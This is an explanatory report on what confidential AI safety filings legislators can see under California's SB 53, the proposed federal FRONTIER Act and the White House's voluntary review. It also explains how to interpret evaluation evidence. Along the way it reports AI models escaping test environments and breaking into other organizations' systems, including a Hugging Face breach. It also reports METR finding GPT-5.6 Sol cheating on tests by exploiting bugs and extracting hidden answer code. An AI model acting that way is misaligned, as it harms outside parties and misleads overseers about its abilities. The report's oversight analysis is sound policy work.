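# Technical expertise in legislatures that oversee AI regulators

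## What do AI companies report in confidence, and what reaches legislators?

Governments depend heavily on AI companies for the information they need to oversee advanced AI. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have enacted reporting duties for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These developers publish some safety documents and send others to a government body in confidence. The confidential material may be a risk summary, an incident report, or the full text of a document published with redactions. The officials who receive these filings answer to a legislature, which has to judge whether they are doing their job, often without seeing the filings.

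### Regulators, legislatures and two kinds of secrecy

An AI regulator is a public body that sets or enforces rules for AI developers. In California, much of that work falls to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), which is better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes. The closest federal equivalent is a small testing unit in the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models but cannot order a company to do anything. It is called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and until recently was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The executive branch set it up, and Congress has never formally authorized it, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported in June 2026.

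Legislatures oversee AI regulators by calling officials and executives to hearings, requesting documents by letter, and issuing subpoenas. They also set the agency's budget, and their auditors examine how it performs. These tools work better when legislators already know what to ask for. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. Twenty-three House members then wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complaining that the company had not yet released the relevant logs. Members also wrote to OpenAI's Sam Altman. Neither man had publicly responded when MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* appeared in August.

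Those letters were based on what the companies had chosen to announce. In September, ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Mandatory confidential filings are meant to fix this, at least for the agency that receives them.

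A filing can be kept secret as confidential business information or as classified information. Confidential business information is commercially sensitive material, including trade secrets, that the law protects from publication. A reader doesn't need a security clearance, but does need the owner's permission or a legal right of access, and usually has to promise not to disclose it. Classified information is material that the federal executive branch has formally restricted on national security grounds. A reader needs a clearance (an official finding that the person can be trusted with it) and a "need to know", meaning that the person's task requires that particular document.

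State agencies cannot classify information, so a developer's report to California does not become classified when the state receives it. Federal filings could be protected as trade secrets, classified, or both. For example, a company might submit its own tests of how much a model helps with a pathogen to the federal government as a trade secret, and government scientists might then add findings that the executive branch classifies.

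### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or begun to. Every covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk.

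Large developers must also send OES a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Internal use means running a model inside the company, for instance to write code or help build the next model. A company may use a model this way for months before the public learns it exists, so these summaries may be the only notice any government gets of an unreleased system. OES must limit access to "personnel with a specific need to know", a phrase from the handling of classified material, though the summaries need not be classified.

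Every covered developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the text of the statute reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, the standard report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved.

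Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is hurt, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains. An AI agent that escapes a test and breaks into another company's servers may therefore never appear in a filing. However, National Law Review's summary also lists a model deceiving its developer to subvert safety controls as a reportable incident, and some escapes might qualify.

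Under the statute, OES or the state's Attorney General may, but need not, send the Legislature individual incident reports and reports from company whistleblowers. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. They face no deadline, and legislators cannot compel them to share a report. The list of what they may forward omits the quarterly internal-use summaries. The clause does not forbid sharing those summaries, but together with the need-to-know rule it gives a cautious official good grounds to refuse. All three kinds of filing are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so legislators cannot get them through a public records request either.

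Beginning January 1, 2027, OES *must* send the Legislature an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. OES must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If a developer had discovered a qualifying incident on January 5, 2026, OES would have had the developer's report by January 20. The Legislature would have had no right to hear of the incident for almost a year, and would then receive the information without the company's name and combined with other incidents.

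OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer may then comply with the federal rule instead, and that rule "does not need to require critical safety incident reporting to the State of California". A developer that did this could stop filing incident reports with OES, which would then have less to aggregate.

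In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California agencies to propose, among other things, reporting of "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The recommendations came out on November 18, and Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists expanded incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state authority to order an emergency shutdown. Newsom also told agencies to speed up implementation of two newly signed laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations, which assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors. These measures concern what companies must show the state and its assessors, and nothing in the published outline changes what the state must tell the Legislature.

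*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 with SB 53 as laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A single federal statute could replace all three.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and send that official nearly every filing. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. Its five original cosponsors included Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

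Its duties increase across three tiers of developer. A frontier developer is any entity that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" frontier developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A "very large" one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period.

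Section 4, which contains most of the reporting rules, would require developers to publish safety frameworks, model reports and annual compliance audits. Developers could redact these to protect trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that redacts must describe and justify the redaction in the public version, keep the redacted text for five years, and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. If, for security reasons, a developer releases a model only to customers bound to secrecy, it may postpone the entire public report as long as it sends the report to the Under Secretary on time.

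Two kinds of filings would never have a public version. Large developers would send a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use at least every three months, unless they agree on another reasonable schedule with the Under Secretary. All frontier developers would report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of learning facts that support "a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. The list of incidents is broader than California's because it includes loss of control and any unauthorized access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), whether or not anyone is hurt.

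The 72-hour clock starts only when the developer learns of an incident, though, which may be days after it happens. According to the ten members' letter, OpenAI took roughly a week to learn that its model had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, so the 72 hours would have started only then.

The Under Secretary must review every developer's report and limit access to "only personnel with a specific need to know". California's equivalent limit applies to internal-use reports, while this one also covers incident reports.

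State attorneys general, who are outside the federal executive branch, have a right to get past this limit. They may opt in to receive both the incident reports and the quarterly risk summaries. Congress has no such option. It would get an annual report, the first due by January 1, 2028, with "anonymized and aggregated information" about incidents that the Under Secretary has reviewed, minus anything that would compromise a trade secret, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The report would not draw on the quarterly risk summaries. A state attorney general could therefore read a developer's account of losing control of its model, while the chair of the House committee that wrote the law would have to wait for the aggregated information in the annual report. Readers may learn little from totals, particularly when so few companies file.

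Section 5 would also require every very large developer to retain an independent verification organization, licensed by the Under Secretary, with access to unredacted records, systems and staff. The organization would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If new information undermined an earlier finding that the developer's safeguards were adequate, the organization would have seven days to file a supplement. These reports would probably be the scheme's most useful documents for judging the regulator, because they would record what a qualified outsider thought was wrong and what the Under Secretary therefore knew.

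Congress would get the high-level summary and redacted copy that the developer posts publicly within 30 days. The federal Attorney General and any state attorney general who has opted in may challenge a redaction as overbroad, and the Under Secretary must then review it. Congressional committees have no part in that procedure. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, would also give it a yearly study of the market for verification organizations.

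The bill's only express exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law under which anyone may request agency records, covers the assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials filed under section 5. Incident reports and quarterly summaries fall under section 4, so to keep them secret the Under Secretary would have to rely on the Act's general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. These exemptions matter less for legislators because the Act does not allow agencies to use them to withhold information from Congress, and committees keep their general power to demand documents. But committees have to specify what they want, and the bill gives Congress few ways to learn that a particular document exists.

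The exception is emergency orders, which the Secretary of Commerce could issue under section 8 to suspend or restrict work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could last up to 45 days provisionally and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Within three days of issuing an order, the Secretary must send four committees a copy, the reasons for the order and any technical assessment that the department has prepared. The committees are Senate Commerce, House Energy and Commerce, and the Judiciary Committee of each chamber. The documents must be unclassified as far as practicable but may include a classified annex. The committees also get notice within seven days when an order ends or a court blocks it, and a report every six months on how the Secretary has used the power.

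This is the only place in the bill where named committees receive recent technical evidence about an identified company, and they receive it only if the Secretary has acted. If a verification organization concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. If the Secretary then decides to do nothing, the bill doesn't require anyone to tell Congress, even though that is the decision an overseer would most want to examine.

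Section 9 of the bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the section's targets. If the bill displaced SB 53's reporting duties, California's Attorney General could still opt in to the federal reports, but the Legislature would lose the source of its annual report.

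None of this is law, and the text may change. The House Energy and Commerce Committee has the bill, and in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, effective January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan is reworking the bill and may advance it without Obernolte, who has not signed on to her changes. Her version would override only less strict state laws, widen incident reporting, and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. None of the reported changes concerns what Congress itself would receive. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

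### The federal voluntary review

For now, the federal government relies on a voluntary arrangement. An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished a framework for these reviews by the start of August. People familiar with the meeting told Semafor that officials briefed a handful of invited companies on August 4 and said the framework would not be published. Companies that weren't invited worried about opting in to a process they knew little about.

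The administration and the companies also don't have to release the test results or disclose who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Altman mentioned it in an interview, where he called the process "productive".

Nothing on the public record shows that Congress has received the framework or a single review result, and letters from its members suggest that it had not. On August 3 five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models, in "an unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary", within 30 days. One of them was Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, who sees more secret material than almost any other legislator. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White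 House AI Model Oversight* quotes the senators as writing that "many questions of implementation remain". *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the framework was still unreleased two months later and that two Democratic senators were asking how far industry had influenced it. A few members may have been briefed privately, but none has publicly described a briefing.

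Outsiders have done no better. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But around the start of November, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

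The Commerce Department's testing centre also used to publish assessments of AI models, which any congressional staffer could read. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that in June officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing them while the administration carried out the executive order. The centre kept testing models internally. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

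The centre's place in the government has since become less clear. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration was planning in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. In November two former government officials, speaking anonymously, said in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has no permanent director, and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

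Some observers told AP that closeness to the president could bring the unit more influence and money. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress its findings to suit the industry. Cairncross and Kratsios both hold posts that require Senate confirmation, so a congressional committee can call them to testify. But an informal chain of command leaves few documents to request, so a committee would struggle to learn who changed a test result or decided not to run the test.

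In November, more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues write that when an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to draw on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to work out the cause and inform Congress's response. Such contacts can respond quickly, but this approach depends on whom members know, and none of the contacts has a duty to answer.

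The table sets out what each regime would put in legislators' hands without anyone's permission.

| Regime | Document | Who receives it | What legislators get by right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Quarterly summary of internal-use risk | OES | Nothing |
| SB 53 | Incident report, within 15 days | OES | Anonymized annual totals from January 1, 2027; individual reports only if OES or the Attorney General chooses |
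| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Quarterly summary of internal-use risk | Under Secretary; state attorneys general who opt in | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | Incident report, within 72 hours | Under Secretary; state attorneys general who opt in | Anonymized annual totals, first due by January 1, 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Unredacted copies of published safety documents | Under Secretary | The redacted public version |
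| FRONTIER Act | Verification organization's assessment, at least every six months | Under Secretary and the developer; state attorneys general who opt in; federal Attorney General on request | The public summary and redacted copy |
| FRONTIER Act | Emergency order | The developer | For four committees, a copy within three days, with the reasons and any technical assessment |
| Voluntary review (in operation) | Testing framework | Officials and invited companies | Nothing |
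| Voluntary review | Review results | Officials | Nothing |

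## Who in Congress may read a confidential filing?

Legislators can request filings that the law doesn't require anyone to send them. Whether they succeed depends on who asks and why the filing is secret. If it contains trade secrets, a committee can usually get it, but a single member usually can't. If it is classified, a member may be able to read it even if her own advisers cannot.

### Trade secrets

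A clause of the Freedom of Information Act, now 5 U.S.C. 552(d), stops agencies from using the Act's exemptions to withhold information from Congress, but it doesn't require them to hand anything over. A company can still argue that some other law protects its documents.

In 1975 Representative John Moss asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, for companies' data on natural gas. According to the trial court's opinion in *Ashland Oil, Inc. v. FTC*, the FTC refused on October 24 because the data were trade secrets. Five days later Moss asked again, this time as chairman of the House commerce committee's oversight subcommittee. Ashland Oil sued to keep the FTC from giving him the company's estimates of its gas reserves on federal land. In 1976 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled in *Ashland Oil Inc v. Federal Trade Commission* that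 the FTC could share the estimates with the subcommittee.

Two years later the same court decided *Exxon Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (1978), which concerned data on uranium holdings that a Senate subcommittee wanted. By then the companies accepted that Congress could have their trade secrets. They asked for ten days' warning before the FTC released them, and for a guarantee that the subcommittee would publish nothing without a majority vote. The court refused both requests. It reasoned that a compulsory delay could obstruct an investigation, that giving a document to a committee does not make it public, and that judges must presume committees will act responsibly. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corporation* (1980), the court restated that the FTC may not deny Congress confidential documents, even if they contain trade secrets.

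"Congress" here means either chamber, or a committee or subcommittee acting within its authority. In *Exxon* the court wrote that being elected does not give a member the power to subpoena whatever interests him. Even a chair needs authority from the committee's rules, and the court cited an earlier case in which a chair's subpoena was invalid because only the full committee could issue one. The court told the FTC to check that a request for trade secrets was properly authorized before answering it. In *Owens-Corning* the majority declined to require that check by court order because it feared needless disputes between the agency and legislators. Judge Wald dissented on this point because she thought *Exxon* already required it.

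The Department of Justice (1980) took the same view of single members in a letter to the FTC. It compared a member of Congress to one director on a company's board, who cannot act for the board without its permission. The department argued that if any member could demand exempt records, each would have broader powers than a committee, which can issue subpoenas only on matters within its jurisdiction. Agencies may still choose to share exempt documents with a member if no other law forbids it. The Trade Secrets Act usually forbids it for trade secrets, which agencies cannot release without legal authority, so even an official who wanted to share them would need a proper committee request.

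These rulings concern the FTC, which treats a formal letter from a committee as a subpoena, but another agency might wait for an actual subpoena. The FTC's statute also banned making trade secrets *public*, so the court could reason that a committee isn't the public. The FRONTIER Act's need-to-know limit is worded differently, and an Under Secretary could argue that it excludes legislators. A committee would probably win that argument, given how reluctant the judges were to obstruct an investigation, but the dispute could delay it by months.

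Companies can also negotiate some protection in advance. *Exxon* did not rule out an agency promising to notify a company before sharing its secrets with Congress. Developers in the White House's voluntary review may have such promises, but outsiders can't check while the framework is unpublished. Congress has since required the FTC, under section 57b-2 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, to tell a company immediately when a committee requests material that the company has marked confidential. Notice gives the company time to lobby the committee but doesn't let it block the request. Covington's *When Congress Seeks Cos. Nonpublic Info From Regulators* (2022), a law firm's briefing for businesses, warns that in many cases even trade secrets are not immune from congressional investigators.

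*Exxon* also offers a partial remedy for a committee that doesn't know which documents exist. The judges refused to stop FTC officials from discussing the general nature of their data with members or staff before any formal request. An AI regulator could likewise mention that a troubling report had arrived and leave the committee to ask for it, though the ruling doesn't require officials to do so.

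A committee chair has more power than an ordinary member to demand information from a company. In September 2026, two senators wrote to Sam Altman about the Hugging Face attack. Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee, opened an investigation, and Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, urged Altman to let federal cybersecurity agencies examine OpenAI's models, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. Hawley's questions could lead to a subpoena if his committee's rules permit one, while Van Hollen, writing on his own, could only ask. Democrats will take over the committee chairs in January 2027, and some members whose letters went unanswered in 2026 may then be able to send formal demands.

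### Classified information

Members of Congress don't need security clearances. The Constitution sets the qualifications for their office, and Congress cannot add a clearance requirement by ordinary law, according to *Security Clearance Process* (2023) from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research agency. By tradition, the government treats anyone who holds a constitutional office as trustworthy enough to see secrets. House members, unlike senators, must swear not to disclose classified information without authorization.

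Members still can't read everything, because the executive branch decides what to send and the committee that receives it decides which other members may see it. Staff also need a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. Clearances come in three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Some Top Secret material is also Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), which concerns intelligence sources and methods and requires separate approval. The abbreviation for the combination is TS/SCI.

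The House and Senate set different limits on their staff. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), updated in May, and on accounts of a change the Senate made in 2021.

| Employer | Staff who may hold a clearance | Access to SCI |
|---|---|---|
| House member's personal office | Two | None |
| Senator's personal office | Two, or three for senators on certain committees, plus the TS/SCI aide added in 2021 | One aide |
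| House or Senate committee | Those in positions the chair selects | Some staff |

A senator may have a third aide with a security clearance if the senator sits on Armed Services, Foreign Relations, Homeland Security or one of two Appropriations subcommittees. Membership of Senate Commerce, which would receive emergency AI orders under the FRONTIER Act, does not qualify a senator for a third cleared aide, although party leaders can waive the limit. A senator may also have one cleared fellow or official on loan from the executive branch.

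Before 2021, senators' personal aides could hold Top Secret clearances but could not see sensitive compartmented information (SCI). Senator Chris Murphy had pressed for a change since at least 2019, when he offered and then withdrew an amendment. Senators on the Intelligence Committee had less need for the change because each already had a designated committee aide with SCI access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Classified Access Opposed by McConnell Gets Renewed Senate Push*. In November 2021, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced that every senator could choose one personal aide to apply for a TS/SCI clearance, according to First Branch Forecast's *Senate Personal Offices Now Allowed a Staffer With TS/SCI Clearance* (2021). The Hill's *Senators’ personal office staffers to get top security clearance* (2021) reported that this clearance slot was in addition to the existing ones.

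As of May 2026, House rules still barred personal aides from access to sensitive compartmented information, along with anyone who worked for both a member and a committee. House staff also can't get interim clearances, which let some executive branch employees start work while investigators finish checking them. House staff can wait a year or more for a clearance decision, according to *FY2027 legislative branch appropriations proposals* (2026) from the advocacy group AGI (the initials don't stand for artificial general intelligence). That figure is hard to check because the House Sergeant at Arms restricted the circulation of his report on waiting times.

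### Reading rooms, notes and leaders-only briefings

A reader with clearance usually has to go where the document is kept. The House allows Top Secret material to be stored only in a certified secure room called a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). Senators may not keep Top Secret documents in their personal offices or discuss anything above Secret there.

The committee that holds a document can add its own conditions. When a member from outside the House Intelligence Committee asks to see its files, the committee may grant full access, show her part of the material, give her only a briefing, or refuse. It also decides whether she may take notes or bring a cleared aide, and the executive branch can ask it to restrict access further. The House Armed Services Committee's rules are more open and give access to any House member with the appropriate clearance and a need to know.

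A ban on notes matters more when a document is detailed. A member can remember that officials expect a cyberattack, but she will struggle to remember how often a model completed each of forty test tasks, under which safeguards, and how the results differed from the previous quarter's. Without notes or an aide, she would have to rely on the officials' summary.

Some intelligence never reaches a full committee. In certain situations, the executive branch may report a covert operation only to the "Gang of Eight", the top Republican and Democrat in each chamber and on each intelligence committee. By custom, it may tell only the four senior intelligence committee members about other especially sensitive intelligence activities. Neither practice would cover an ordinary safety test of a commercial model. But evidence from a spy that a foreign government had stolen a model's weights might go only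 to the four intelligence committee members, and the leaders of the commerce committees would not see it.

### One risk summary, two kinds of secrecy

Suppose Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act and a member of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wants to see a developer's latest quarterly summary of risks from internal use. She is a lawyer, and she wants the AI adviser in her personal office to read it for her.

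If the summary is a trade secret, the Under Secretary can refuse her written request, just as the FTC refused Moss. She can then ask the committee's chair to send a formal request. If the chair declines, perhaps because he belongs to the other party or doesn't want a fight with the developer, she cannot compel the Under Secretary herself. If the chair agrees, the committee should get the summary, with a warning that it contains trade secrets.

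A member's adviser needs the committee's permission to read the confidential summary, but doesn't need a clearance. Judges leave the handling of such documents to Congress, so the chair could share the summary with members' aides or restrict it to committee staff. If the adviser leaks the contents, the developer may be able to sue him. The judges in *Exxon* thought the possibility of such a suit would deter leaks.

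If government scientists add their own findings and the executive branch classifies the combined document, the member can read it without a clearance as long as the department agrees to share it with her. Whether her adviser can read it depends on the classification. If it is Secret or Top Secret, she can give him one of her two staff clearance places and ask the Sergeant at Arms to start the clearance process. The department must also agree that he needs to know what the document contains. If the clearance takes a year, the developer will have filed about four more summaries before he reads this one.

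If the findings come from intelligence sources and the document is SCI, a House member's personal aide can't read it, even if he already holds a TS/SCI clearance as a military reservist. AGI reports that the House does not let personal aides use such a clearance. A part-time job with the committee wouldn't help, since the House counts shared employees as personal staff. The member could read the document herself, but she couldn't describe it to him. She could also ask a cleared committee aide to read it, if the committee has one who understands AI testing. A senator could give her single TS/SCI place to an AI adviser, but her defense or intelligence aide would then have to do without it.

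### Requests for classified briefings in 2026

Legislators can also ask officials to brief them in person, which avoids some of these problems because members need no clearance to attend. But the officials choose what to present, and members may leave without a document to study.

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration in August in response to decisions that officials had made in private, and offered to accept a classified annex. The administration had forced Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI had also limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. MeriTalk reported that the senators called this a "black-box" process and asked for a framework set out in law.

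On September 14 Schumer, by then the minority leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators. He wanted senior officials to explain how the administration was testing powerful AI models, restricting technology transfers to China and preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). The briefing would have included senators who don't sit on the Intelligence Committee and rarely see this kind of material.

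As minority leader, Schumer could not force the administration to agree. Early reports of his demand mention no reply, and it is unclear whether the briefing took place. Three weeks later, Gold reported, Democrats were still pressing the White House about its testing framework. House Speaker Mike Johnson preferred that Congress meet with the companies' chief executives, an idea he said he had raised with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. In such a meeting, executives could explain their own tests but not what government testers had found.

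*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) objects to nine closed forums that Schumer organized as majority leader. It says technology executives had extraordinary access to senators there, while the press and public could not assess the executives' claims. It also says the forums contributed to the failure of several AI bills, which is harder to establish because Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning negotiations. The concern about unchecked claims applies even more strongly to classified briefings, because a senator can discuss what officials told her only with people cleared to hear it, whereas after the forums she could ask an outside expert whether an executive's claim was plausible.

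## What must a reader know to judge an AI safety filing?

Suppose the House member's request succeeds, and she and her adviser may both read the developer's quarterly risk summary. To judge it, they must understand what the developer claims, see whether the evidence supports those claims, and notice what the developer left out so that they can demand it. Someone can have one of these skills without the others. A lawyer with a good glossary might follow every sentence but miss that the test was too small to show much. A statistician might catch that but not think to ask whether the developer had tested an outdated version of the model.

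Outsiders can't read the confidential filings, so three of the four examples below come from published documents with similar contents. The other is a hypothetical filing.

### One model, three measurements

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests AI models for several developers. Its best-known measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this by how long a task takes a human expert. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model may need only minutes.

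To calculate a horizon, METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model about eight times on each, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, *p(t)* is the model's chance of success, and METR chooses *a* and *b* to match the results. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p(t)* is 50%, which happens when *a* equals *b*·log *t*.

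METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated when tested, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same software setup. The model's test result depended on how METR scored those attempts.

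| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | — |

How a tester scores cheating can change the estimated horizon substantially. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task that takes a person 20 hours. It solves the task honestly three times, cheats four times and fails three times. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30%, which suggests a horizon below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%, which suggests a horizon above 20 hours. If the tester discards the four cheating attempts, the rate is three out of six, or 50%, which puts the horizon at 20 hours.

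Any one of METR's three figures would mislead if reported alone. "About 11 hours" suggests that Sol was no better than Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February and METR put at about 12 hours, according to Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. "Over 270 hours" is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. But that figure extrapolates far beyond the test, because none of METR's roughly 230 tasks took longer than 30 hours, as its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) had explained in March. The confidence interval around the 71-hour estimate runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust.

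A developer could truthfully put any of these figures in a confidential filing, and a legislator would have no public METR post to compare it with. To understand "11.3 hours", she would need to know that the model has a 50% success rate on tasks that take humans that long, and that these are mostly software tasks. METR (2026) reported, in a note on the measure's limits, that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. To check the 11.3-hour figure, she would need the confidence interval and the rule for scoring cheating.

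She should also ask how often the model cheated and what it did. For someone overseeing safety, a model's tendency to break rules may matter more than its score. And she should ask for the other evidence behind the tester's conclusion. METR judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this judgment partly on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

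Even a precise time horizon would not show how well the model does ordinary work. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than on METR's tests. To narrow this gap, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, including one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of those designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

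### "No significant difference" in a laboratory trial

Filings about biological risk may cite experiments with human participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

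The trial mainly measured how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A developer could truthfully write that "a randomized trial found no significant difference between novices with and without AI", and a hurried reader would take this to mean that AI doesn't help.

The trial can't support that conclusion, because only nine people completed the core tasks. On these numbers, AI could have done anything from cutting the chance of success by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Far fewer people succeeded, and the researchers calculated that, if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

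The researchers combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the data are consistent with a small harm, no effect or a substantial benefit. They estimated the probability of some benefit at about 85%. People with AI also got further through the procedures even when they didn't finish, and they completed the cell culture task about six days sooner.

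These results also wouldn't justify a critic of the developer in claiming that AI makes novices 40% more likely to succeed, because the interval is too wide and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The results suggest that the AI models probably helped a little, and probably did not make success on a typical task more than about 2.6 times as likely.

That reading applies only to the models in the trial, which dated from mid-2025. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and gained access to GPT-5 in August. If a developer cited the trial in late 2026 as evidence about a new model, a reader would need to notice that the evidence was more than a year old and ask for tests of the new model.

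The results also depend on who used the models. Participants had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience and received four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. More skilled users might have got more help. But the models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the public versions might have helped less. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

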